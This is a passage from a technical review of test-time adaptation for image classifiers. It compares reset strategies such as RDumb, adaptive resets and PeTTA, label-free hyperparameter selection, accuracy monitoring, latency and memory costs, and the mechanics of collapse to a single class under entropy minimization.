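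Each CCC image has two corruptions applied in sequence, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, or 21 levels. With 15 × 14 ordered pairs of corruptions, there are 92,610 combinations. Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for each combination, about 463 million images in all.

These measurements make it possible to control the difficulty of each run. A run starts with one corruption at the severity that brings the unadapted model's accuracy closest to a target, then moves gradually to the next corruption. Each step either lowers the first corruption's severity or raises the second's by 0.25, whichever keeps accuracy closer to the target. The targets are 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) and 2% (Hard). Each step lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, with random cropping and flipping. Combining the three step lengths with three orderings of the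 corruptions gives nine runs per level, each with 7.5 million images.

Press and colleagues propose RDumb, which resets the model every 1,000 steps. It uses the loss from ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on parameter changes. ETA ignores inputs whose entropy exceeds $0.4\ln 1000 \approx 2.76$ or whose predictions resemble the running average of past predictions, and it gives more weight to the remaining inputs with more confident predictions. The table shows mean accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50.

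| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Statistics-only adaptation beat the source model on every level, so Tent's drop below the source model comes from the accumulated changes to γ and β. On the Easy level, these changes turned a gain of 8.5 points over the source model into a deficit of 30.2. Resetting added 7.9 points on Easy, 37.8 on Medium and 9.4 on Hard, measured as the difference between ETA and RDumb, which use the same loss function. Comparing Tent with RDumb would overstate the effect of resetting because their loss functions also differ.

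At a batch size of 64, a run of 7.5 million images takes about 117,000 steps, and RDumb restores the source parameters about 117 times, or once every 64,000 images. Between resets, the severities change 64 times at the fastest speed and about 13 times at the slowest, so a reset rarely coincides with a change in the data.

Press and colleagues chose the interval with labels, on four corruptions outside the standard 15:

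| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

The exact reset interval matters little between 500 and 2,000 steps. On each of these corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A model that resets every 1,000 steps is therefore near its best accuracy most of the time. However, the streams in this search had only 750,000 images and a few corruptions, so the best interval may differ for other data or losses.

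EATA's penalty works almost as well as resetting on this network, but it is less reliable on others. On the Medium level, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer scored 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. Resetting can also fail to help. On the Hard level, a Swin transformer, another type of vision transformer, scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. Resetting limits how long an error can persist, but adaptation can still reduce accuracy between resets.

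### What a reset costs

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* criticizes RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and the reset interval is another setting to choose. For teacher-student methods, the paper instead keeps the teacher fixed at the source parameters, so that the student's errors cannot affect it. The teacher is usually a slow-moving average of past students. With the usual averaging factor of 0.999, the source parameters' share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and below 1% after 5,000, which explains why an averaged teacher only delays the decline in accuracy.

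Despite these drops, RDumb had the highest average accuracy of all the methods in the paper, 53.3%, over five long streams with batches of 64. The best method with a fixed teacher reached 50.4%. With batches of 10, the fixed-teacher method did better, with 48.8% against RDumb's 46.2%.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the drops by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, and the others raised it by an average of 4.32. On average, then, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about two points. Resets still improve accuracy overall because they prevent much larger losses later. On the Hard level of CCC, ETA reached 0.32% accuracy without resets and 9.77% with them.

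After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches on average to regain its earlier best performance. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of all steps. Since only 40% of resets were harmful, the figure should be closer to 9%.

### Resetting when something looks wrong

Lim and colleagues propose Adaptive and Selective Reset, which decides both when to reset and how many layers to restore. It averages the logits over a batch, applies softmax to get class probabilities $q_c$, and computes their concentration:

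$$C_t = \sum_c q_c \log q_c$$

This is the negative of an entropy, so it rises as the model favors fewer classes. The method resets when $C_t$ exceeds $\bar C_{t-1}$, its own moving average. The share of layers to restore, counted back from the output, is

$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(C_t - \bar C_{t-1})$$

with $r_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_r = 20$ for a ResNet-50. An excess of 0.01 therefore restores the last 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more restores all of them. Lim and colleagues start from the output because earlier research on noisy labels found that corruption begins there. A separate term pulls important parameters toward their averages from before the resets.

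They tested the reset rule, without that term, on top of ROID, which already blends some of the source weights back in at every step. The table gives accuracy on CCC in percent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.74 | 40.19 | 11.81 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.56 | 39.77 | 14.06 |
| ROID with Adaptive and Selective Reset | 50.70 | 41.72 | 19.36 |

For a method that already has some protection, periodic resets hurt slightly on the easier levels and helped only on the hardest, while the adaptive rule helped on all three. With ETA as the base, the complete method beat RDumb by 1.7, 2.5 and 7.3 points.

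Restoring only some layers provides much of its benefit even without the formula that varies their share. In the complete method, average accuracy over the three levels was 35.39% when every layer was restored at each trigger, 37.93% when the last half was always restored, and 38.32% when the share varied. Replacing the trigger with a fixed interval worked best at 20,000 steps, with 35.86%. RDumb's interval of 1,000 steps gave only 7.66%, so it evidently does not carry over to methods with other safeguards.

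Triggered resets also depend on details that are hard to set without labels. When Lim and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of logits, accuracy on the Hard level fell to 0.69%. They tuned the settings on 5% of one Hard run and used them on every benchmark, but the factor that sets the initial threshold was 0.5 for the ResNet-50 and 0.0005 for a vision transformer. The complete method was also slower than ROID, taking 0.200 seconds per batch compared with 0.125.

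Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, uses a different kind of trigger. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the prediction entropy $H$ and resets when

$$\frac{|H-\mu|}{\sigma} > k$$

with $k = 2.5$ working best of three values. A second version replaces entropy with the divergence between current predictions and a reference distribution. Because of the absolute value, the rule responds to a sudden fall in entropy as well as a rise. It detects that something has changed, and the result resembles a per-domain reset for which the method finds the boundaries itself.

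Mishra tested four variants on the Medium level of CCC, with streams of one million images. A full reset restores the source parameters, and a soft reset moves every parameter partway back.

| Method | 1,000 images per step | 2,000 | 5,000 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 37.41 | 42.71 | 44.71 | 41.61 |
| Entropy trigger, full reset | 43.13 | 44.25 | 45.22 | 44.20 |
| Divergence trigger, full reset | 42.68 | 43.53 | 45.03 | 43.75 |
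| Entropy trigger, soft reset | 40.16 | 40.59 | 44.28 | 41.67 |
| Divergence trigger, soft reset | 43.35 | 37.77 | 43.82 | 41.65 |

The paper's conclusion claims gains of three to five points, but the average gains are 2.6 and 2.1 points for full resets and almost zero for soft ones. Most of the gain comes from the fastest stream. On the slowest, the gain is about half a point or less, which could easily be chance given three runs per speed and no reported spread. Partial resets succeed in Adaptive and Selective Reset, but that method restores the later layers completely and does not reset the earlier ones, so its success is consistent with the weak result for soft resets.

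### Conditions that return

A full reset also discards what the model has learned about conditions that will come back. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) gives the example of a surveillance camera, which is exposed to the same lighting changes every day. Its experiments repeat a sequence of corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class arriving close together.

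Their method, PeTTA, never resets. It tracks the average features of each predicted class and measures their squared distance $D$ from the corresponding averages on source data, scaled by the source variances. Averaging $1-e^{-D}$ over the classes predicted in a batch gives a divergence $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which controls two settings:

$$\lambda_t = \delta\,\lambda_0, \qquad \alpha_t = (1-\delta)\,\alpha_0$$

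Here $\lambda_t$ is the strength of the pull toward the source parameters, and $\alpha_t$ is the rate at which the teacher follows the student. When $\delta$ reaches 0.9, the teacher follows at a tenth of its usual rate. Another loss term keeps the predictions close to those of the source model. PeTTA needs at least a small sample of unlabeled source data for the feature statistics, so it is not strictly a fully test-time adaptation method.

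On ImageNet-C, PeTTA's error fell from 65.3% on the first visit to 59.1% on the fourth and was 60.2% on the last. RDumb's error stayed between about 72% and 73% throughout, and the source model's was 82.0%. PeTTA's drop of about six points over the first four visits roughly measures how much retained knowledge reduced its error. On CIFAR-10-C the reduction was only about two points.

The gap between PeTTA and RDumb is much less informative. Press and colleagues reset RDumb after every 1,000 steps, but Hoang and colleagues describe it as resetting after every 1,000 images, which is about 16 steps with batches of 64. ETA needs about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy, so if the description is literal, Hoang and colleagues' version of RDumb rarely had time to adapt.

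Two later studies found the opposite ranking on CCC. On the Medium level, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% accuracy for PeTTA and 39.4% for ETA with periodic resets. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports 13.4% and 37.0% for the same two methods. On repeated CIFAR-10-C, however, that paper found PeTTA more accurate than RDumb, at 83.7% compared with 81.1%. PeTTA's advantage may be mainly on streams where classes arrive in clusters, since it keeps a class-balanced memory of past images and uses more robust normalization statistics.

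### Why short streams look safe

The same teacher-student paper reports results for Tent and RDumb on four test sequences, each run once and then 20 times in a row. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. In DomainNet-126, a model trained on photographs is tested on other styles of image, such as paintings and sketches. The table gives accuracy in percent with a batch size of 64.

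| Test data | Source | Tent, once | Tent, 20 times | RDumb, once | RDumb, 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5 | 77.8 | 20.1 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 42.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7 | 58.0 | 18.4 | 58.9 | 59.0 |

Running each sequence only once would suggest that Tent is safe on all four. The good results on short streams are therefore compatible with the failures on CCC. The 256-batch CIFAR-10-C stream on which Tent's advantage grew was only slightly longer than the 200 steps ETA takes to reach its peak. The usual ImageNet-C protocol restores the model after 782 steps, exactly when the corruption changes, so it amounts to a well-timed version of RDumb.

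Long streams are riskiest when conditions are severe or keep changing, because each new condition starts from parameters that carry errors from the previous ones. Tent's error was lower after 100 passes over the MNIST test set (about 7,900 steps) than after ten, but that stream had a single, fairly mild shift. On the joined ImageNet-C sequence, which has about 11,700 steps and 15 severe corruptions, Tent's average accuracy was 15.6%, below the source model's 18.0%.

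### Matching the schedule to the stream

| Stream | Schedule to try first |
|---|---|
| A complete, stored set from one source, with no urgent predictions | Offline, one pass |
| One stable condition lasting up to a few hundred batches | Online, without resets |
| Conditions that change at known times, such as a new scanner | Per-domain reset |
| A long stream with unknown or gradual changes | Online with periodic resets |
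| A long stream with severe, irregular changes, and some labeled data for tuning | Triggered reset |
| Unrelated single images | No adaptation, or MEMO if time permits |

When conditions recur and the operator can recognize them, saving a separate γ and β for each condition is simpler than using PeTTA. It is best to save each copy after a few hundred steps and reload that same copy whenever the condition returns, because continuing to update the saved copy would turn the separate periods into one long adaptation stream.

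For periodic resets, 1,000 steps is a reasonable starting point with ETA's loss, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025. Tent also updates on the unreliable inputs that ETA skips, so it probably needs a shorter interval. In the search by Press and colleagues, resetting every 500 steps was only 0.7 points worse than resetting every 1,000, a small difference compared with the losses on CCC.

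## Setting learning rate, batch size and compute budget without labels

Resets limit how long a bad update can harm the model, but the learning rate and batch size largely determine whether updates are bad. Prediction entropy is an unreliable guide for choosing both without a labeled validation set, because the settings that lower it most are often the ones that ruin the model.

### How much the settings matter

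Kim and colleagues ran Tent with a 40-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, using 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The table gives error in percent.

| Learning rate | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.51 | 94.41 | 73.28 | 51.57 |
| 0.005 | 97.61 | 81.49 | 43.47 | 38.46 |
| 0.001 | 87.80 | 40.10 | 35.62 | 35.25 |
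| 0.0001 | 57.37 | 41.54 | 38.93 | 38.61 |

The worst setting does about as well as guessing, which gives 99% error with 100 classes. The best setting has 35.25% error, 63 points lower than the worst, with the same network, images and loss. The table doesn't include the error without adaptation, but 35.25% is very close to what Lim and colleagues obtained with Tent on a network whose source error was 46.8%. If the two networks are the same, Tent increased the error at a batch size of 4 at every learning rate in the table.

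Setting the learning rate too high is much worse than setting it too low. At a batch size of 128, a rate ten times the best one does 16.3 points worse, while a rate one tenth of the best does 3.4 points worse. The harm from a low rate is limited because Tent turns into statistics-only adaptation as the rate approaches zero, but there is no comparable limit on the harm from a high rate.

### Noisy statistics and too many steps

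Small batches hurt Tent in two ways. They make the batch statistics noisier, since the standard error of the mean is about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as large with 4 images as with 128. They also lead to more updates, each of which follows a noisier gradient. The 10,000 images of one corruption make 79 batches of up to 128 images but 2,500 batches of 4. If all steps pointed the same way, Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 could move a scale or shift by about 0.08 over 79 steps and 2.5 over 2,500.

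Lowering the learning rate reduces only the error caused by the update steps. At a batch size of 4, it cut the error from 87.80% to 57.37%. AcTTA, the method with adjustable activation functions, had an error between 55% and 56% at all three learning rates tested with that batch size. This suggests that no learning rate can bring the error below about 55%, probably because the batch statistics are noisy.

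The rate should therefore be lower for smaller batches. Lowering it in proportion to the batch size keeps the rate times the number of updates constant, and Wang and colleagues did this for ImageNet. The grid supports this as a cautious rule for smaller batches, but not for larger ones. Rates of 0.001 at 16 images, 0.005 at 64 and 0.01 at 128 are nearly proportional to the batch size, yet the error rises from 40.10% to 43.47% and then 51.57%. Larger batches seldom need a higher rate, since Tent improved by similar amounts at batch sizes from 32 to 512 with a fixed rate in Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10-C study.

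The published values are not optimal even on familiar benchmarks. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) tests four learning rates on four ImageNet-C corruptions, with batches of 64 and a reset before each corruption. Average error fell from 56.4% at a rate of 0.0001 to 52.2% at 0.0004, the highest rate tested and 1.6 times the published one. A stream without resets would probably favor a lower rate.

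### Choosing between settings

One solution is to tune on other labeled data, as Rusak and colleagues did with their four extra corruptions. A model's developer can do the same by corrupting labeled images from the task and then deliver the settings with the model, but an operator who receives only the model can't tune this way.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared this with criteria that need fewer labels or none. They ran Tent on batches of 10 at four learning rates from 0.0000156 to 0.001, each with and without momentum, and used each criterion to select one of these eight candidates. The table gives Tent's accuracy in percent.

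| Criterion | Data needed besides the model and stream | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 53.6 | 18.0 | 54.7 |
| Accuracy on the test stream | All its labels | 60.2 | 31.4 | 52.2 |
| Accuracy on 100 test images | 100 labels | 59.2 | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| Accuracy on another shifted data set | That set, labeled | 59.6 | 31.1 | 52.1 |
| Accuracy on source data after adaptation | Labeled source data | 59.9 | 28.0 | 49.9 |
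| Consistency | None | 59.6 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Neighborhood density | None | 40.8 | 28.0 | 49.9 |
| Lowest prediction entropy | None | 5.3 | 1.5 | 8.2 |

Consistency measures how stable the predictions are when noise, blur or color changes alter the image. Neighborhood density measures whether inputs with similar features get similar predictions. Only the last three criteria meet the constraints of the fully test-time setting.

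Choosing settings by entropy failed badly because a collapsed model is extremely confident. Choosing by consistency came within 1.6 points of the label-based choice on all three data sets, the best result among the strict options for Tent. But Cygert and colleagues found that consistency differed only slightly between good and poor settings, and for EATA on ImageNet-C, choosing by consistency gave 23.4% accuracy when 36.0% was available.

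On DomainNet-126, no candidate matched the unadapted model. Tent had reached 58.0% on the same data with batches of 64 in the teacher-student study discussed earlier, so the batch size was probably the cause. A search over learning rates alone would not reveal a batch-size problem. The source model and statistics-only adaptation should always be among the candidates.

The length of the stream also affects which settings work. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with the settings chosen on ImageNet-C and 60.4% with the best candidate settings. So at least one candidate worked on the long stream, but tuning on the shorter stream did not select it.

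The way settings are chosen can also change which algorithm looks best. When Cygert and colleagues chose settings with test labels, EATA ranked second of the seven methods and Tent sixth. Tent outperformed EATA under four of the five criteria that don't use test labels. With settings tuned on another data set, EATA scored 14.6% on ImageNet-C and Tent scored 31.1%. The TTAB benchmark, from *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), compares methods after choosing their settings with test labels. Cygert and colleagues object that this is too optimistic and favors methods with more settings to tune. Their objection seems right for anyone choosing a method to deploy, although the comparison still measures what each method could achieve.

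Even the strict criteria are hard to apply in practice. Comparing eight candidates takes eight times the computation of running one, and Cygert and colleagues score each candidate over the whole stream, when the predictions have already been issued. An early choice can also change. In one run on ImageNet-R, the candidate with the best consistency steadily lost accuracy until another replaced it as the best at around batch 1,100. Comparing a few candidates on a recorded stretch of the stream is more practical.

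### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy from how often models agree. Across many models, accuracy on source data and accuracy on shifted data often lie close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{source}}) + b$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The share of inputs on which two models predict the same class usually follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so it can supply $a$ and $b$, and the line then converts a known source accuracy into an estimate for the shifted data.

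The relation does not hold for some shifts but is much stronger after adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error of the estimate was 5.9 points for unadapted models and 0.8 for models adapted with Tent. On tumor patches from a new hospital, it fell from 13.5 to 2.3, but on ImageNet-C only from 6.0 to 4.6. Kim, Sun and colleagues partly explain this with a simple linear model on Gaussian data, where the linear relation holds exactly if the shift only rescales the class means and covariances. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine similarity between source and shifted class means rose from 0.69 to 0.99 after Tent, so the remaining shift was mostly a change in scale.

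If the linear relationship holds, the setting with the highest accuracy on source data should also be the best on the shifted data. The table shows how many points of accuracy Tent lost by using the selected learning rate instead of the best one. The alternative in the last column favors settings with low prediction entropy and high marginal entropy, and needs no source data.

| Test data | Source accuracy | Prediction entropy alone | Both entropies |
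|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.72 | 8.88 | 2.24 |
| ImageNet-C | 9.70 | 20.49 | 1.49 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.80 | 10.16 | 4.73 |
| Tumor patches | 1.14 | 48.37 | 46.41 |

Source accuracy works poorly on ImageNet-C because models adapted with very low rates depart from the line. Combining the two entropies works fairly well with many classes but fails on the tumor patches, which have only two classes. Confident predictions split evenly between them can still be wrong half the time. Kim, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs source data, which puts it outside the strict setting, although 5% of the original amount was nearly as good for estimating accuracy.

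### Monitoring for harm

A setting that works at first can fail later, so an operator also needs a warning during use. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm that uses no test labels. It flags each input on which the highest class probability is below a threshold. For classification error, the central inequality is approximately

$$\text{error so far} \;\ge\; \text{share of test inputs flagged} - \text{share of source inputs flagged but correct}$$

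If the monitor has flagged 45% of the test inputs, and 8% of source inputs were flagged even though the source model classified them correctly, the average error on the stream is at least 37%. The alarm sounds when this bound, minus a margin for sampling error, exceeds the source model's error on source data by more than a chosen tolerance.

Because Tent keeps lowering the model's uncertainty, a fixed uncertainty threshold would soon stop flagging errors. Schirmer and colleagues recalibrate the threshold after each update by running the adapted model on 1,000 labeled source images. At a batch size of 64, this adds about 16 forward passes per update, and recalibrating less often would reduce this number. The method also falls outside the strict fully test-time setting because it needs labeled source images, although a developer could supply them with the model.

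In tests on a vision transformer, the monitor raised no alarm on clean ImageNet images and raised one within 25 steps under severe Gaussian noise. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by running Tent at a learning rate of 0.1. They limit the probability of a false alarm to 20%, provided that correct predictions are not flagged too much more often on the test stream than on source data, which can't be checked without test labels.

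The monitor averages over the whole stream, so it reacts slowly to a late failure. If a model runs for 1,000 batches at 20% error and then gets every prediction wrong, the average takes about 67 more batches to pass 25%, and adding a margin for sampling error lengthens the delay. An alarm also does not show whether the shift or the adaptation caused the high error. Tent could be reducing the error on a shift so severe that it is still far above the source level.

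### Time and memory

*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports how many milliseconds each part of the process took on a desktop graphics card with batches of 64.

| Model | Method | Until the prediction | Update afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Source model | 38.7 | 0 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Statistics only | 41.0 | 0 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Tent | 41.1 | 56.1 | 97.1 |
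| ViT-B/16 | Source model | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Tent | 98.5 | 132.4 | 230.9 |

Tent takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as long as the source model, somewhat more than the two forward passes estimated earlier from the operation count. Almost all the extra time comes after the prediction. If there are pauses of at least 56 milliseconds between requests, a ResNet-50 user would wait only about 2 milliseconds longer for a prediction.

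Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because Tent has to keep the normalized values for the backward pass. ResNet-50 has about 11.1 million of them per image. At four bytes each, one copy takes 44 megabytes per image, or 2.8 gigabytes for a batch of 64, compared with 102 megabytes for the model itself. Halving the batch halves this memory, so operators of small devices have a reason to use the small batches on which Tent works worst. Accumulating gradients over several small batches reduces the number of update steps but leaves the normalization statistics as noisy as before.

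### Streams that do not wait

In most benchmarks, the next batch arrives only after the update finishes. Alfarra and colleagues instead let batches arrive as fast as the source model can classify them. A method that is $k$ times slower than the source model, with $k$ rounded up, adapts to one batch in $k$, and the most recently adapted model classifies the rest. Tent adapts to one batch in three.

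On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a reset before each corruption, this raised Tent's error on a ResNet-50 from 57.3% to 61.6%. Statistics-only adaptation stayed at 68.5% error, so about 60% of Tent's advantage over it remained. A higher learning rate did not remove the increase, which was between 3.7 and 4.7 points at all four rates tested.

Without resets, the result reversed. Over sequences of all 15 corruptions in 11 orders, Tent's average error was 84.6% when the stream paused for every update and 65.6% when it did not pause and Tent skipped two thirds of the updates. With fewer updates, errors accumulated more slowly, much as they would with a lower learning rate.

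Alfarra and colleagues assume that one copy of the model can make predictions while another adapts. Sreeram and colleagues point out that small devices often can't run both. In their version, a single model both predicts and adapts. It can store at most one batch while it updates, and any other batch that arrives during the update gets no prediction. The table gives the percentage of all ImageNet-C images classified correctly, counting images without a prediction as errors.

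| Time between batches (ms) | Source model | Statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.9 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 16.6 |
| 56.4 | 18.2 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| 79.8 | 18.2 | 31.7 | 34.9 |
| 112.8 | 18.2 | 31.7 | 42.9 |

At the fastest speed, Tent classified only 41% of the batches, with 40.3% accuracy on those. It overtook statistics-only adaptation somewhere between 56 and 80 milliseconds per batch. The comparison with Alfarra and colleagues suggests that a busy device should skip updates but never predictions. With 56.4 milliseconds between batches, each prediction leaves about 15 milliseconds to spare, enough for one 56-millisecond update every four batches if the device can queue a batch.

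Stopping the updates early can make accuracy collapse if the frozen model normalizes with the wrong statistics. Sreeram and colleagues gave each method a fixed time to adapt and then froze the model. Tent made 18 updates in one second, and its accuracy then fell to 0.1%. The drop came from the normalization statistics rather than the affine parameters, because the evaluation had discarded the source statistics and, after freezing, used running averages built from those 18 batches. ETA failed in the same way, and keeping its source statistics raised its overall accuracy on impulse noise from 0.5% to 22.7%. An operator who freezes Tent should keep normalizing with the current batch's statistics, which adds only about 2 milliseconds. The vision transformer, which has no stored statistics, did not have this problem.

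### A working procedure

The steps below combine these findings. The factor of four between candidate learning rates comes from the search by Cygert and colleagues, and the rest is partly judgment.

1. **Record a stretch of the stream**, ideally as long as the planned time between resets. Run the source model and, if the network has batch normalization, statistics-only adaptation on it as baselines.
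2. **Use batches of 64 to 128** if memory and delay allow. Below 16, don't use Tent with pure batch statistics.
3. **Start from the published learning rate** for the optimizer and lower it in proportion for smaller batches. With Adam, 0.001 at 128 images becomes 0.000125 at 16. With SGD on ImageNet models, 0.00025 at 64 becomes 0.0000625 at 16.
4. **Compare that rate with a quarter of it** by consistency on the recorded stretch. If the two are close, take the lower one. Never choose by prediction entropy.
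5. **Measure the time** for a prediction and an update, and update only as often as the gaps between batches permit.
6. **Log for every batch** the prediction entropy, the marginal entropy, the number of predictions per class, the distance of γ and β from their source values, and any skipped updates. On every tenth batch or so, also log how often Tent disagrees with the better baseline.
7. **Restore the source parameters and divide the rate by four** if disagreement keeps growing while marginal entropy falls. A change in the true class frequencies can look similar, so inspect some inputs first. Falling prediction entropy alone is no reason for alarm.
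8. **Spend any labels on disagreements.** Inputs on which Tent and the baseline agree cannot show which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 10% of inputs, and that among 100 randomly chosen disagreements Tent is right on 45 and the baseline on 25. Tent is then ahead by about 2 points overall, with a standard error of 0.8.
9. **Stop adapting** if Tent does not beat the baseline on those labels, or if the warning signs return at the lower rate. Go back to the better baseline instead of freezing the latest γ and β, which may already carry the damage.

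## Recognising and preventing collapse to a single class

Restoring the source parameters ends a collapse but does not remove its cause, which is the entropy loss. A model that assigns probability 1 to the same class for every input has a mean prediction entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. A classifier that is always correct and certain also has a mean entropy of zero.

Tent can reach this solution by changing only γ and β. In the earlier one-channel example, the class weights were (1, 0, −1) and the biases were all 1. Setting γ to 0 removes the input from the calculation, and setting β to 10 then gives every image the logits (11, 1, −9), with an entropy of about 0.0005. Much the same can happen at the last normalization layer of a real network, where no later layer normalizes the result.

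*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) traces collapse to the two points where the entropy gradient vanishes. Gradient descent moves predictions away from the point where all classes are equally likely and toward the point where a single class is certain.

### How a small excess grows

Suppose there are two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the logit of A minus the logit of B, and $p$ the probability of A. In this notation, the two-class gradient from earlier is

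$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

so descent raises $z$ for inputs that the model assigns to A and lowers it for inputs that it assigns to B. If every input had its own parameters, no prediction would ever change sides. But all inputs share γ and β. If input $i$ has one normalized feature $x_i$ and $z_i = \gamma x_i + \beta$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ on $n$ inputs changes its $z$ by

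$$\Delta z_i = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j (x_i x_j + 1)\,z_j\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

The factor $x_i x_j + 1$ determines how strongly input $j$ moves input $i$. Take six inputs of class A with $x = 0.5$ and four of class B with $x = -0.5$, and start from $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, where the model classifies all ten correctly. The factor is 1.25 within a class and 0.75 between classes, so the larger group pulls the smaller one along. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1:

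| Updates | Probability of A, class A inputs | Probability of A, class B inputs | Inputs labeled A | Mean prediction entropy | Marginal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 6 | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.611 | 0.671 |
| 14 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.488 | 0.577 |

For the first 13 updates, accuracy stays at 100% and entropy falls, so adaptation appears to be working. The 14th update changes the predictions for all four class B inputs to A. From then on, all ten inputs push β in the same direction.

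With features of 1 and −1, the factor between the classes would have been zero, and this model could not have collapsed even with nine inputs of one class and one of the other. An excess of one class therefore does the most damage when the distribution shift has also given the classes similar features.

Results from Mummadi and colleagues fit this account. They used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to each ImageNet-C corruption at the highest severity, and measured accuracy after one and five passes over the images. On the seven corruptions where accuracy was below 45% after one pass, it fell by at least 9 points by the fifth. On the other eight, it changed by less than 2 points. The largest drop was on contrast, from 27.5% to 1.3%.

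Collapse also depends on the model's starting point. *COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Tent on a vision transformer. When adaptation to each corruption started from the source model, Tent's accuracy on snow was 10.5%, compared with 24.5% for the source model itself. When snow followed seven other corruptions without a reset, Tent's accuracy was 54.7%. The earlier updates had evidently made the predictions good enough for entropy minimization to work, so a reset can also return a model to a state from which it collapses.

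A collapsed model does not recover by itself, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when predictions are certain. In the same study, SAR, a successor of Tent, went through 15 corruptions without resets and with its recovery mechanism apparently switched off. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% on snow to 26.5% on frost and 0.1% on fog. It stayed at 3.1% or below on all later corruptions, including brightness, where the source model scored 64.5%.

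### What batches and frozen weights prevent

Averaging over a batch lets updates toward different classes cancel, which helps when a single batch has an excess of one class by chance. It doesn't help when the source model overpredicts a class under the shift, because every batch then has the same excess. Updating on one image at a time doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Han and colleagues ran Tent on a vision transformer with one image per update, and separately on a stream sorted by class. Average accuracy was 51.8% and 52.9%, respectively, and in both cases Tent fell below the source model only on snow and frost.

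Batch normalization offers some additional protection because each layer subtracts what all the images in a batch have in common, including any shared drift from earlier layers. Layer normalization averages within one image, so a pattern common to all images can pass through it.

The one-channel example shows that a model can collapse even when every weight except γ and β is frozen. The clearest benefit of freezing the others is that the damage stays in γ and β (and, with batch normalization, the current statistics), so restoring a few tens of thousands of numbers undoes it completely.

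EATA and SAR both try to remove the harmful gradients. EATA uses the filter and penalty described earlier. SAR skips inputs likely to produce large, noisy gradients and looks for parameter values around which the loss is flat. Filtering alone may not be enough. When Zhang and colleagues discarded various proportions of the least certain inputs from snow-corrupted data, accuracy still rose briefly and then collapsed.

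### Rewarding variety as well as confidence

A more direct remedy is to subtract the marginal entropy from the loss. With $p_i$ as the prediction for input $i$ and $\bar p$ as the average over $n$ inputs,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) - H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

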